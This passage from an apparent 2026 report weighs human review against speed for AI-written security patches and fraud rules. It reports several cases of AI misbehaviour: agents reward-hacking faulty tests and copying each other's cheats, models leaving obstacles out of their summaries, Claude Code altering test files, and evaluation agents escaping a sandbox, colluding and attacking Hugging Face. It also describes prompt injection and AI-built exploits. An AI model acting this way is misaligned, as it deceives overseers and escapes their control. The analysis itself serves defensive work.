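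### More vulnerabilities, but no change in the median time to fix

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 vulnerability records (CVEs) published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

AI has probably contributed to the increase, but the records don't show how much. Only 2,290 records from 2026 list an AI system as the finder, which is less than 5% of the increase. The true share is higher, perhaps much higher, because most records don't list any tool. Records that companies and projects published about their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. This fits the accounts of companies such as Google and Cloudflare that search their own code with agents, though better reporting could also contribute.

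The time from report to fix has changed little since 2016. Lbath and colleagues measured it in a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports vulnerabilities to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond with a fix. The median for fixed vulnerabilities was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but its data covered only six weeks and 28 cases.

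The median time to fix leaves out vulnerabilities that remain unfixed, so it can stay the same while maintainers fall behind. Suppose a company receives 100 reports in one year and fixes 50 of them, each in about 100 days. The next year it receives 300 and again fixes 50 at the same speed. The median is still about 100 days, but 250 of that year's reports remain unfixed, compared with 50 from the year before.

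The sample also provides little evidence about AI-generated reports sent to volunteers. None of its advisories credits an AI system, and the deadline gives software makers a reason to act that they wouldn't have with a report without a deadline.

Developers of Google's Chrome browser fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may be clearer or more urgent than the others, so AI isn't necessarily the reason for the faster fixes. Chrome also has paid developers and its own patching agents, which many open-source projects lack.

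### From invalid reports to valid ones at curl

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has documented the change in several posts that Lbath and colleagues cite. In July 2025, in *Death by a thousand slops*, he complained that most of the vulnerability reports he received were invalid. Only about 5% of curl's reports that year proved to be real vulnerabilities, so the project had to examine about 20 reports to find each one.

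In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty, which had paid people for valid reports. By October he was describing a large volume of high-quality reports, but said most of the vulnerabilities had low or medium severity. The title of another October post was a call to handle minor curl vulnerabilities in the open.

Ending the bounty may have discouraged people from sending unchecked AI output in the hope of payment. But models also improved a great deal during those months, and in June curl joined Patch the Planet, whose engineers check reports before sending them. One project's history isn't enough to separate these possible causes.

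Maintainers can have more work when reports improve, because each fix needs a patch, a test and someone to review them. If 5% of 100 reports are valid, the project has 95 to reject and five vulnerabilities to fix. At 90%, it has ten to reject and 90 to fix.

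## How reliably people and reviewing agents catch bad changes

Human review protects users only if reviewers notice bad changes. A merge record shows that someone accepted a patch, but not how closely they read it. Trail of Bits found about one regression for every six merged patches, although an engineer and a maintainer had approved each patch. That figure doesn't give the share of bad patches that reviewers catch, because nobody counted the bad patches that reviewers rejected.

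### How developers treat agents' security changes on GitHub

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. A keyword search found 2,598 that might be security-related, and three of the researchers confirmed 1,293 of them, or 3.85% of all the pull requests examined. About 500 of these repaired vulnerabilities. Most of the others added security features, changed settings or updated third-party components.

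| Closed pull requests | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,130 | 30,154 |
| Share merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median time to close | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| Mean time to close | 97 hours | 38 hours |

Developers merged 54% of the vulnerability fixes, the lowest share for any type of security change.

Much of the large gap in median times comes from the mix of agents. Codex and Cursor, whose pull requests closed fastest, submitted about 70% of the whole sample but less than a third of the security-related pull requests. The gap is much smaller for any single agent. Copilot's median was 18 hours for security changes and 13 hours for others, while Claude Code's was about five hours and two hours. The mix could also explain part of the difference in merge rates, since developers merged 87% of Codex's security-related pull requests and only 50% of Copilot's.

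Siddiq and colleagues also looked for early signs that developers would reject a security-related pull request. A long title was the strongest sign in their statistical model. Rejected pull requests changed 2,720 lines on average, compared with 1,873 for merged ones. Words such as "password" or "token" in the title made little difference. None of these signs is very informative. The most accurate of the five prediction models was right 71% of the time, compared with 61.5% for always guessing "merged".

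Developers may sensibly reject large changes because they are hard to understand, but a small patch can also be wrong. For example, Codex added a single-condition guard to libsndfile that left the cause of the flaw in place.

Slower review and fewer merges suggest that developers are cautious, but they don't show that the caution catches errors. Suppose two projects each receive 100 patches, 20 of them wrong, and each merges 62. The first project's reviewers reject all 20 wrong patches and 18 good ones. The second project's reviewers reject patches at random, so about 12 wrong ones get through. Siddiq and colleagues likewise treat their own measures as signs of perceived risk rather than of correctness.

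Time to close is also a poor measure of reading time. A pull request that waits overnight for a one-minute glance has a time to close of many hours. Half of Codex's security-related pull requests closed within about four minutes, which leaves little time for careful reading. However, the developer who requested the change may have read it before opening the pull request.

Reviewers may also get less explanation of agents' changes. *Automated vs. Human Security Patching Patterns in Pull Requests* (Wang, Do and Jermier, 2025) compared merged security changes from a larger version of the same dataset. Descriptions averaged about 180 tokens (words or parts of words) for agents and 1,220 for people. The human average comes from only 169 pull requests, so a few very long descriptions could have raised it considerably.

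### What people miss when they read code

Researchers can measure detection directly by planting a known flaw in code and asking people to review it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) did this with code that fails to check its input properly, a mistake similar to OpenSSL's missing length check. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises the experiment as showing that developers often missed this vulnerability, although it is common and easy to detect. Many of those who missed it found it once told it was there, so they had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it.

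*Less is More* (2022) tested whether reviewers detect more security problems when they are told to look for them, and whether adding a checklist of what to look for helps. The instruction raised detection, but adding the checklist made no significant further difference. The experiment involved 150 developers, according to *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022).

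Reviewers of a security patch already know that security is at stake, which should help them. But they also know which vulnerability the patch is meant to fix, and that may distract them from another route to the same flaw or a new flaw in the patch. These experiments didn't test for that distraction, because participants looked for a vulnerability in ordinary code rather than judging whether a repair was complete.

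Repairs are so hard to judge that people often disagree about them. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.31 for people who judged patches independently. Kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84 when pairs of raters shared a rubric written for the specific bug. The rubric gave the cause, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.

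A rubric written for one bug gives a reviewer much more guidance than a general checklist. It can also lead reviewers to make the same mistake, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Someone also has to understand the bug before writing the rubric, and 1Password's researchers say review can't avoid that work.

### Labels, passing tests and overtrust

Reviewers can trust a patch too much or too little because of where it came from. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed people two patches for each of four real Java vulnerabilities and asked them to choose the better one. Language models had written all the patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch in each pair and a language model the other, and let them change their choices.

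Participants abandoned their choice in 17.2% of cases when the researchers attributed it to a language model, compared with 6.5% when they attributed it to a person. The students accounted for the whole difference. The 14 professionals abandoned their choice in two of 28 cases under either label, but the group is too small to rule out a bias.

Both patches in each pair passed their tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that both were sound, so the experiment measures preference, not how many bad patches people would catch. Some participants who distrusted a label just switched to the other patch, though distrust could help if it made people read more carefully. Labels can also increase trust. Iannone and colleagues cite earlier work by Papotti and colleagues in which reviewers more readily accepted patches from a specialised security tool than from a general repair tool.

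In their explanations, the professionals mentioned how easy the code was to understand in 43% of answers and security in only 27%, while students mentioned security most often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests. If so, telling reviewers that all checks have passed could make them less likely to look for errors that the checks miss.

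Some participants barely read the code. The researchers asked eight simple factual questions about the patches, such as the name of a new function, and discarded 26 of the 119 responses (22%) for having at least five wrong answers. Most participants were students earning bonus points, so professionals reviewing their own product may be more careful. Still, a company's count of approvals can include some from reviewers who missed basic facts about the code.

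People can also rely too heavily on a model while writing a patch. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, cite studies in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it, and in which people kept relying too heavily on AI despite explicit warnings. They designed an experiment to test whether the same happens in vulnerability repair. Participants can run one set of tests as often as they like, while a hidden set checks whether the patch also stops other ways of exploiting the flaw.

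Their pilot, with eight doctoral students, didn't show the expected harm. Two of the 16 submissions made without a model passed the visible functional tests but failed a security test, compared with none of the 16 made with a model. People with a model took 13.8 minutes on average, and those without took 15.6. The pilot is inconclusive because the differences in patch quality were not statistically significant and it used GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model. The planned study of 60 freelance developers would be a much better test.

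### Measuring detection among fraud analysts

These experiments all concern code, so their detection results may not apply to fraud analysts, who work from incomplete labels and can't resolve a doubt by running a program.

A company could measure how often its own analysts catch bad rules by adding rules with known mistakes, such as a reversed score threshold, to the review queue. The release system would have to block these rules even if a reviewer approved them. If reviewers caught 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. A larger test would narrow that interval. The same method works for patches.

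### Sixty patches and five reviewers

Even good reviewers can't catch errors in patches they have no time to read. Suppose agents produce 60 patches a day, each patch takes 45 minutes to review, and a company has five reviewers who each have six hours a day for the work. They can review 40 patches a day, so the other 20 go unread or get only a quick look. If the company holds those 20 back instead, the queue grows by 100 patches every five-day week.

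The result depends heavily on what counts as a review. Wang and colleagues, who built the patching agent Kumushi, cite 16 minutes for a person to judge whether a patch fixes the cause. At that speed the team could judge all 60 patches in 16 hours. But a reviewer who approves a patch for release also has to look for side effects, the most common type of error in Team Atlanta's experiment.

The company could also use the 30 hours to review all 60 patches for 30 minutes each. Suppose 15 of the patches are wrong and a 45-minute review catches 80% of the wrong ones. In 30 hours, reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen patches. On average, they would catch eight wrong patches, and seven would get through if the company released the other 20 patches unread. The 30-minute reviews would do better if they caught more than 53% of the wrong patches. The company can't choose sensibly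 between these policies without measuring how the share of wrong patches caught changes with review time.

Reducing the number of patches may help more than reading them faster. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, 37% of findings were duplicates. If the same share of the 60 patches were duplicates, removing them would leave about 38, and the five reviewers could give each one the full 45 minutes.

### Agents as reviewers

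An agent can read all 60 patches, so many companies have one model check another's work. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a model judge was about 90% accurate when measured against careful human assessments of patches for 79 Linux kernel bugs.

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), a model drafted a rubric for each bug, people corrected it, and a separate model used it to judge patches. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 90 of 115 patches. In 22 of the 25 disagreements, it approved a patch that people considered invalid, and in the other three it rejected one they considered valid. The researchers suggest using such a judge to discard bad patches and having people read the ones it approves. A company that skipped human review of approved patches would be relying on the judge's less reliable verdict.

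These scores are probably higher than a judge would achieve on a newly discovered vulnerability. The rubrics drew on the official fix, which doesn't exist yet when a reviewer sees the first patch for a new flaw. The judge in *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of 353 security tasks, also had the official fix, along with the test results.

*SecProbe* had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each patch twice, in separate sessions. The two ratings were within 20 points for 312 patches. Experts reviewed the remaining 41 and judged 29 incomplete, including some that had passed every test. Sending disagreements to experts is a good use of their limited time, but two ratings can agree and both be wrong. The model may make the same mistake about a vulnerability in both sessions, and that patch would not be sent to an expert.

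Judges do much better when they can see the results of running the software. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) asked a model to decide whether an agent had exploited a vulnerability, using the results of running the attack on three versions of the software. The model's verdicts had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. Judging a patch is harder, though, because it has to stop every variant of an attack, and no single run can prove that it does, whereas one successful run is enough to prove that an attack works.

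### Errors shared by author and reviewer

A second check is most useful when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the author and other reviewers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patches are wrong and each reviewer misses 20% of the wrong ones. One review leaves 40 wrong patches. A second review leaves only eight if the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, but all 40 if both reviewers miss the same patches.

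Some patches are hard for both people and models to judge. In the rubric experiment, people initially disagreed about 34 of the 115 patches. The model judge wrongly approved 14 of those 34 (41%), compared with eight of the other 81 (10%). A person and a model reviewing the same patch are therefore more likely to both be wrong than their separate error rates would suggest.

Reviewing models from different companies can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same faulty reference. The two grading models in 1Password's experiment came from different companies, yet they missed most copies of the Linux developers' off-by-one error because both relied on the official fix, which contained it.

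It helps more to give the second reviewer different evidence. One reviewer could read the patch while another tries to attack the patched program without seeing the author's explanation. For a fraud rule, the second reviewer could use the original request to list the payments the rule should match, then compare that list with the payments it does match. This comparison would have exposed the faulty group-membership rules in the RulePilot study.

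### Cheating that spreads after a reviewer rejects it

Agents in a team can also copy one another's bad solutions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass it. Similarly, a patching agent might write code that blocks only the proof of vulnerability used to test it.

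When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could see one another's earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Nearly every cheat was labeled "rejected", but the agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test.

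Detection rates depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This result may not carry over to security patches, because code that plainly games a test is easier to recognise than a genuine but incomplete repair.

The experiment suggests how to organise a team of patching agents. Several companies let agents save notes for later runs, and later agents could imitate a rejected patch saved there. Storing the reason for the rejection without the code would be safer. Starting the next task in a fresh session may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

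Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. In a patching system, a reviewer who finds a faulty test should therefore stop the automatic check from accepting more patches until someone repairs the test.

### What an agent's report leaves out

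Reviewers short of time are likely to rely on the agent's summary of its work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

Such an omission can mislead a reviewer even if every sentence in the summary is true. An agent might report that it corrected a length check and that the tests passed, without mentioning that a missing file kept it from running the proof of vulnerability. The reviewer would see a sensible code change and a successful test run, and would not know that the agent had skipped the most important test.

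The testing software can show such gaps by keeping its own list of required checks and marking each one as passed, failed or not run. For a fraud rule, the list would include both backtests, the period in shadow mode and the number of payments with known outcomes. The release system could then block any change with a required check still marked "not run", regardless of the agent's summary.

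## The cost of a wrong change against the cost of waiting for review

While a sound patch or fraud rule waits for a reviewer, it protects nobody. If attackers are quick enough, the wait can do more harm than the mistakes the reviewer would have caught. Experiments in 2026 showed that AI models can sometimes turn a published security fix into a working attack in less than a day, but records of real attacks don't clearly show that attacks have become faster in general.

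### From published fix to working attack

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them to work out what a security fix repaired. Users remain vulnerable until they install the update, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Turning a fix into an attack used to take experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

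Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 18 published fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview produced its first working attack in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The fixes were released to users a median of 19 days after they were published. The tests covered the engine alone, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences.

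The model also built eight attacks from 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Companies that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may be relying on outdated assumptions about which flaws are hard to exploit.

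Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview, but anyone can download Z.ai's model GLM 5.3. In an experiment at the research group Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 12 hours and the time limit was 48 hours. The test used the whole browser, and the attacker could read a file on the user's computer if the user simply visited a web page.

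Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total. They spent about as much on Chrome and never succeeded. Studying the fixes was not enough to attack the newest Firefox versions, because those attacks also required a second, unpublished vulnerability.

Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's threat researchers found an attackers' tool on an exposed server. The tool compared web applications before and after each patch, then wrote and ran attacks with no person involved. Riley also describes two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working attacks. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used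 models was under way, and it went on to hit hundreds of organisations.

### What records of real attacks show

If many attackers worked this quickly, vulnerabilities should be coming under attack sooner than they used to. Lbath and colleagues looked for this in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Among vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, the median wait has stayed between 2 and 5 days each year since 2022, and 24% to 30% were listed by the day of the record. Neither measure shows a trend. Public attack code appeared later in 2026 than before, a median of five days after the record instead of one or two.

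The survey's 2026 data on attacks end in mid-July, before the release of GLM 5.3 and the attacks on PaperCut, so they can't rule out a more recent change. The median of 2 to 5 days has been steady but is short, so a company that took two weeks to install patches was already too slow in 2022.

Data from a larger catalogue kept by VulnCheck are mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This median is much longer than the survey's because it includes vulnerabilities first exploited long after publication. But the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month stayed at about 200. VulnCheck added only 1.4 exploited vulnerabilities to its catalogue for every 100 CVEs published in that half-year,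 so most flaws never come under known attack.

Mandiant, a security company that is part of Google, found that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch existed.

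Mandiant's figure and the survey's can both be right. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, while Lbath and colleagues count from the CVE record. Mandiant also uses a mean, which a few extreme cases can shift a lot. If attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is −7 days but the median is 3 days. Mandiant's mean had already dropped to 5 days by 2023, so most of its fall came before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

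Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, says that attack timelines have collapsed and that exploitation now occurs within days of disclosure. In the CISA data, "within days" describes 2022 equally well.

### Review before and after publication

Xiao and colleagues studied attacks built from fixes that were already public, and so did Ament and colleagues. A company repairing its own servers can review a patch privately, so the review doesn't give attackers a fix to study. Firefox's 19-day gap began when the fix entered the public code, so a faster review before that point would not have shortened it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then releasing them faster.

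Installing a patch can take far longer than reviewing it. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report which found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. If a company takes a month to install a patch, skipping a four-hour review barely shortens the delay.

Keeping a flaw secret is becoming harder, though. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose agents found it before the public patch. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Waiting is also riskier for projects that review security patches in public pull requests,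 because attackers can read the fix during the review.

### Fraud that ends before the review does

A fraud attack can end before a reviewer approves the rule that would have stopped it. Suppose fraudsters attack a shop for three hours and take $5,000 an hour. An agent drafts a rule 30 minutes into the attack, and a reviewer approves it four hours later. The rule goes live 90 minutes after the attack ends, too late to prevent any of the losses, but it can still turn away honest customers. Releasing the rule as soon as it was drafted could have saved up to $12,500.

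There is little public data on how many hours such attacks last. In the SR-Fraud experiment, the scoring model caught much of the coordinated attack without a new rule. The cost of waiting for review is therefore only the fraud that existing defences miss, which can be much less than the total.

### A test for whether review pays

A company can compare the two costs for a single draft. Review pays when

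p × c × L > a × d + w

Deciding whether to wait for review means comparing the loss that review can be expected to prevent with the combined cost of the delay and the reviewer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the draft is harmful | 5% |
| c | Share of harmful drafts that a reviewer catches | 80% |
| L | Loss from releasing one harmful draft | $200,000 |
| a | Loss for each hour of waiting | $500 or $5,000 |
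| d | Delay in hours | 4 |
| w | Cost of the reviewer's time | $200 |

In this example, review prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $200,000, or $8,000. It is worth doing if waiting costs less than $1,950 an hour. At $500 an hour, the review costs $2,200 in total, and at $5,000 an hour it costs $20,200.

Even when waiting costs $5,000 an hour, review is worth the wait if it takes less than about 94 minutes. A company that often faces urgent attacks could therefore keep a reviewer on call instead of giving up review.

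The cost of waiting for a patch depends heavily on who knows about the flaw. Suppose an attack would cost the company $5 million. If the flaw is public and the chance of an attack is 1% a day, each hour of waiting costs about $2,100, and the four-hour review narrowly fails the test. If only the company knows about it and the chance is 0.01% a day, each hour costs about $21, and the review easily passes.

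Few companies can estimate p and c with confidence. OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53% is a poor estimate of p because it leaves out bad patches that nobody noticed, and because people had reviewed at least some of the fixes. Companies have to measure c by testing reviewers with planted mistakes, and it may be lower for a hurried reviewer at night than for the same person during the day.

### What the test leaves out

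The loss from a harmful change often grows until someone undoes it. If a bad fraud rule blocks honest payments at a cost of $10,000 an hour and nobody notices for 20 hours, L is $200,000. If an alert leads someone to switch the rule off after one hour, L is $10,000. Review then prevents an expected loss of only $400, which is less than the cost of waiting in either example. Good monitoring can therefore replace some review of fraud rules. It helps much less with an incomplete patch, because the patch triggers no alert and the company believes the flaw is gone.

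The test also leaves out the good drafts that reviewers wrongly reject. If they reject 10% of good drafts and each replacement takes eight hours, the average wait per draft grows by about 46 minutes, or $3,800 at $5,000 an hour. But reviewers also sometimes improve drafts they would not have rejected, and the formula doesn't include that benefit.

An average loss can include rare but very large losses. An L of $200,000 could mean that every harmful draft costs about that much, or that one in 100 costs $20 million and the rest almost nothing. A small company might survive a $200,000 loss but not a $20 million one, so it could reasonably insist on review even when the formula favours speed.

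Considering drafts one at a time is also misleading if an agent repeats a mistake in many of them. Sardine's agent misunderstood a device identifier and kept flagging honest customers. If such an agent writes 50 rules in a night, all 50 may be wrong for the same reason, and a reviewer who catches the mistake in the first could prevent the rest.

A wrong change can harm people outside the organisation that makes it. A merchant counts the sales it loses to a bad fraud rule, but not the trouble the rule causes a customer whose payment for medicine is blocked. The maintainers of a shared library bear almost none of the damage when a bad patch breaks other companies' software. A company that counts only its own losses will favour speed over review too often.

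A company that stops reviewing also stops learning how often its agents are wrong. It could keep its estimate of p up to date by sending a random share of drafts to reviewers, including some that it would release immediately under the formula.

### Limited action while the review continues

The formula compares a full review with no review, but a company can also act immediately in a way that limits the harm from a mistake.

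For fraud, an agent could release a narrow rule that expires after four hours unless a person renews it. If the rule can cost at most $3,000 an hour in lost honest sales, L can't exceed $12,000. With the other values unchanged, waiting for review would prevent an expected loss of only $480, so releasing the rule immediately is cheaper even when waiting costs just $500 an hour. A reviewer then has four hours to decide whether to renew it.

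A fraud rule's expiry date offers no protection if the rule renews itself whenever nobody objects. The release system should also cap the number of payments the rule can block, because a rule with a reversed score threshold can turn away most of a shop's customers long before it expires. Fraudsters may return after the rule expires, so someone should review it even if the attack seems to be over.

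A temporary hold delays a payment without refusing it. This suits irreversible transfers, such as the cryptocurrency transfers in Coinbase's account of bank fraud. During a two-hour hold, the company can still release the money to an honest customer or keep it from a thief. But someone has to check each held payment, and if a rule holds 200 an hour and each check takes five minutes, the company needs about 17 people to keep up.

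Software teams can use a temporary block too, by switching off the vulnerable feature or stopping the traffic that reaches it. A company with the vulnerable Spring AI software could have disabled the feature that passed users' text to the evaluator while engineers reviewed a proper fix. Customers would temporarily lose the feature, but the company would not have to trust new code. However, the block may make the real repair seem less urgent, and it may never get finished.

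In a staged release, a patch goes to a small share of servers first and spreads to the rest if nothing breaks. If the first stage covers 1% of the servers, a serious fault harms far fewer customers than it would after a full release. But small stages can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the first stage handles 5,000 requests, the fault has only about a 39% chance of appearing. A patch that breaks nothing but leaves the vulnerability open will pass through every stage.

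Staging also leaves the remaining machines exposed. That may be acceptable on a company's own servers, where attackers can't see the fix, but it is riskier for software the company ships to others. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for installing updates across an organisation, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices. On that schedule, according to Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows attacks before any device received the patch.

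Routine updates to third-party components are good candidates for approval as a class. In a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, 3% of automated security updates broke the build, meaning the software no longer compiled or passed its checks. A broken build stops the release before customers notice, so L is small. An update that builds can still malfunction, but a staged release offers some protection against that.

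### Hostile text in the agent's data

Agents that write fraud rules and patches read a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports, code comments, system logs and the notes customers add to orders. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and can confuse the two. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which text planted in security logs misled a model analysing them.

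False information can also do harm even if it contains no instructions. In 1Password's experiment, models wrote far fewer successful patches when the prompt included a plausible but wrong fix, and someone could deliberately put such a fix in a bug report. A fraudster could imitate the payments of an honest group of customers so that an agent blocks the whole group.

Both risks are greatest during an attack, when the case for skipping review is also strongest. Much of the recent data comes from the attacker, and the agent has little time to compare it with anything else. If a company lets agents release rules automatically during a spike in fraud, attackers can trigger a release by causing a spike.

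Filtering out suspicious text helps only if the filter detects it. Limiting the damage a misled agent can do is a stronger protection. In SR-Fraud, a misled agent could suggest bad conditions, but the rules would still have to pass the admission test and could not block payments that the scoring model rates as low-risk. An agent could also work from structured fields, such as amount and country, instead of customers' notes. It would lose some useful evidence, but attackers would have fewer places to hide instructions.

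### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Agents can also exceed their task without encountering hostile text. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. Lbath and colleagues report that the agents then attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Epoch AI notes that the agents combined several exploits to gain more and more access.

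The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

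These agents were working on security exercises, not on patches or fraud rules, so the break-in doesn't show how often a patching agent would do something similar. But patching agents also often have a working attack, a running system and software that grades the result. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, Claude Code altered test files in some cases that it reported as successes. An agent with wider access might be able to alter the system that runs the tests.

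Lbath and colleagues cite another escape, during cyber testing at the UK AI Security Institute. They also list as unsolved the problem of containing an agent that can find vulnerabilities in its own sandbox.

### Permissions that limit the damage

Isolation keeps an agent's working environment apart from live systems, customer data and, where possible, the internet. OpenAI gives each run in its Defense Factory a fresh environment, manages passwords and other secrets centrally, and monitors the agents as they work. The July break-in is a reason to assume that one barrier can fail, so an agent that escapes should find no stored passwords and no open connection to anything valuable.

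Under least privilege, an agent has only the access its current job requires. A patching agent might read one repository and save changes to a draft copy. A fraud agent might read past payments with names and card numbers removed, and write proposed rules to a test area. Each agent's access should end when its job does, so that it can't be used later by mistake or in an attack.

Lbath and colleagues found no measured results for least privilege and graded the evidence for it as weak. They found somewhat better evidence for dividing software into compartments. After Chrome put different websites into separate processes, reports of one kind of attack between sites fell from nine to two in six months. None of their sources tested these defences against AI attackers. Narrow permissions are still sensible, because they reduce L whether the cause is a mistake, hostile text or an agent pursuing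 the wrong goal.

Separate deployment rights prevent the agent that writes a change from deploying it. A different system deploys the change after checking that a reviewer approved that exact version. If the agent edits the patch after approval, the release fails. The same system can allow emergency fraud rules without approval if they are narrow, expire within hours and stay under a cap on blocked payments. It has to enforce these limits itself, since an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

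Logs should record what the agent read, which commands it ran and what it changed, and they should be stored where the agent can't edit them. They should also include messages between agents, because separate logs of each agent's work could fail to show a plan that hundreds of them share. Logs reduce the damage only if something acts on them in time, for example by suspending an agent that tries to reach a system outside its task.

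A company also has to test its rollback before relying on it. Switching off a bad fraud rule stops new refusals, but staff may still have to release held payments and unlock accounts. Undoing a patch can fail if the new version has changed the format of stored data, and a successful rollback reopens the vulnerability. The company should practise and time the whole procedure on a copy of the system, including the temporary block that will protect the old version. If the practice run takes six hours, the estimate of L has to include at least six hours of damage.

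## What laws, standards and project rules require of human reviewers

Few laws or standards require a person to approve every fraud rule or patch. Most require a documented process in which someone takes responsibility for a change, and several allow software to do the review. Open-source projects and the payment card industry's rules on manual code review most clearly require a human. Data protection law protects the customer whose payment a rule blocks, and a reviewer's approval of the rule doesn't satisfy it.

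### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. Card networks enforce it through contracts. *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) reports that the industry body behind the standard invited comments on the current version, 4.0.1, from 3 June to 20 July 2026.

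The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires a company to review its custom software for vulnerabilities and correct any it finds before release. The review can be manual, automated or both, so an agent could do it alone.

Manual review brings extra duties. Someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must read the change, and management must then approve it. Anyone with formal responsibility for releases can give that approval, executive or not, if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manually reviewed change by a human author therefore takes three people.

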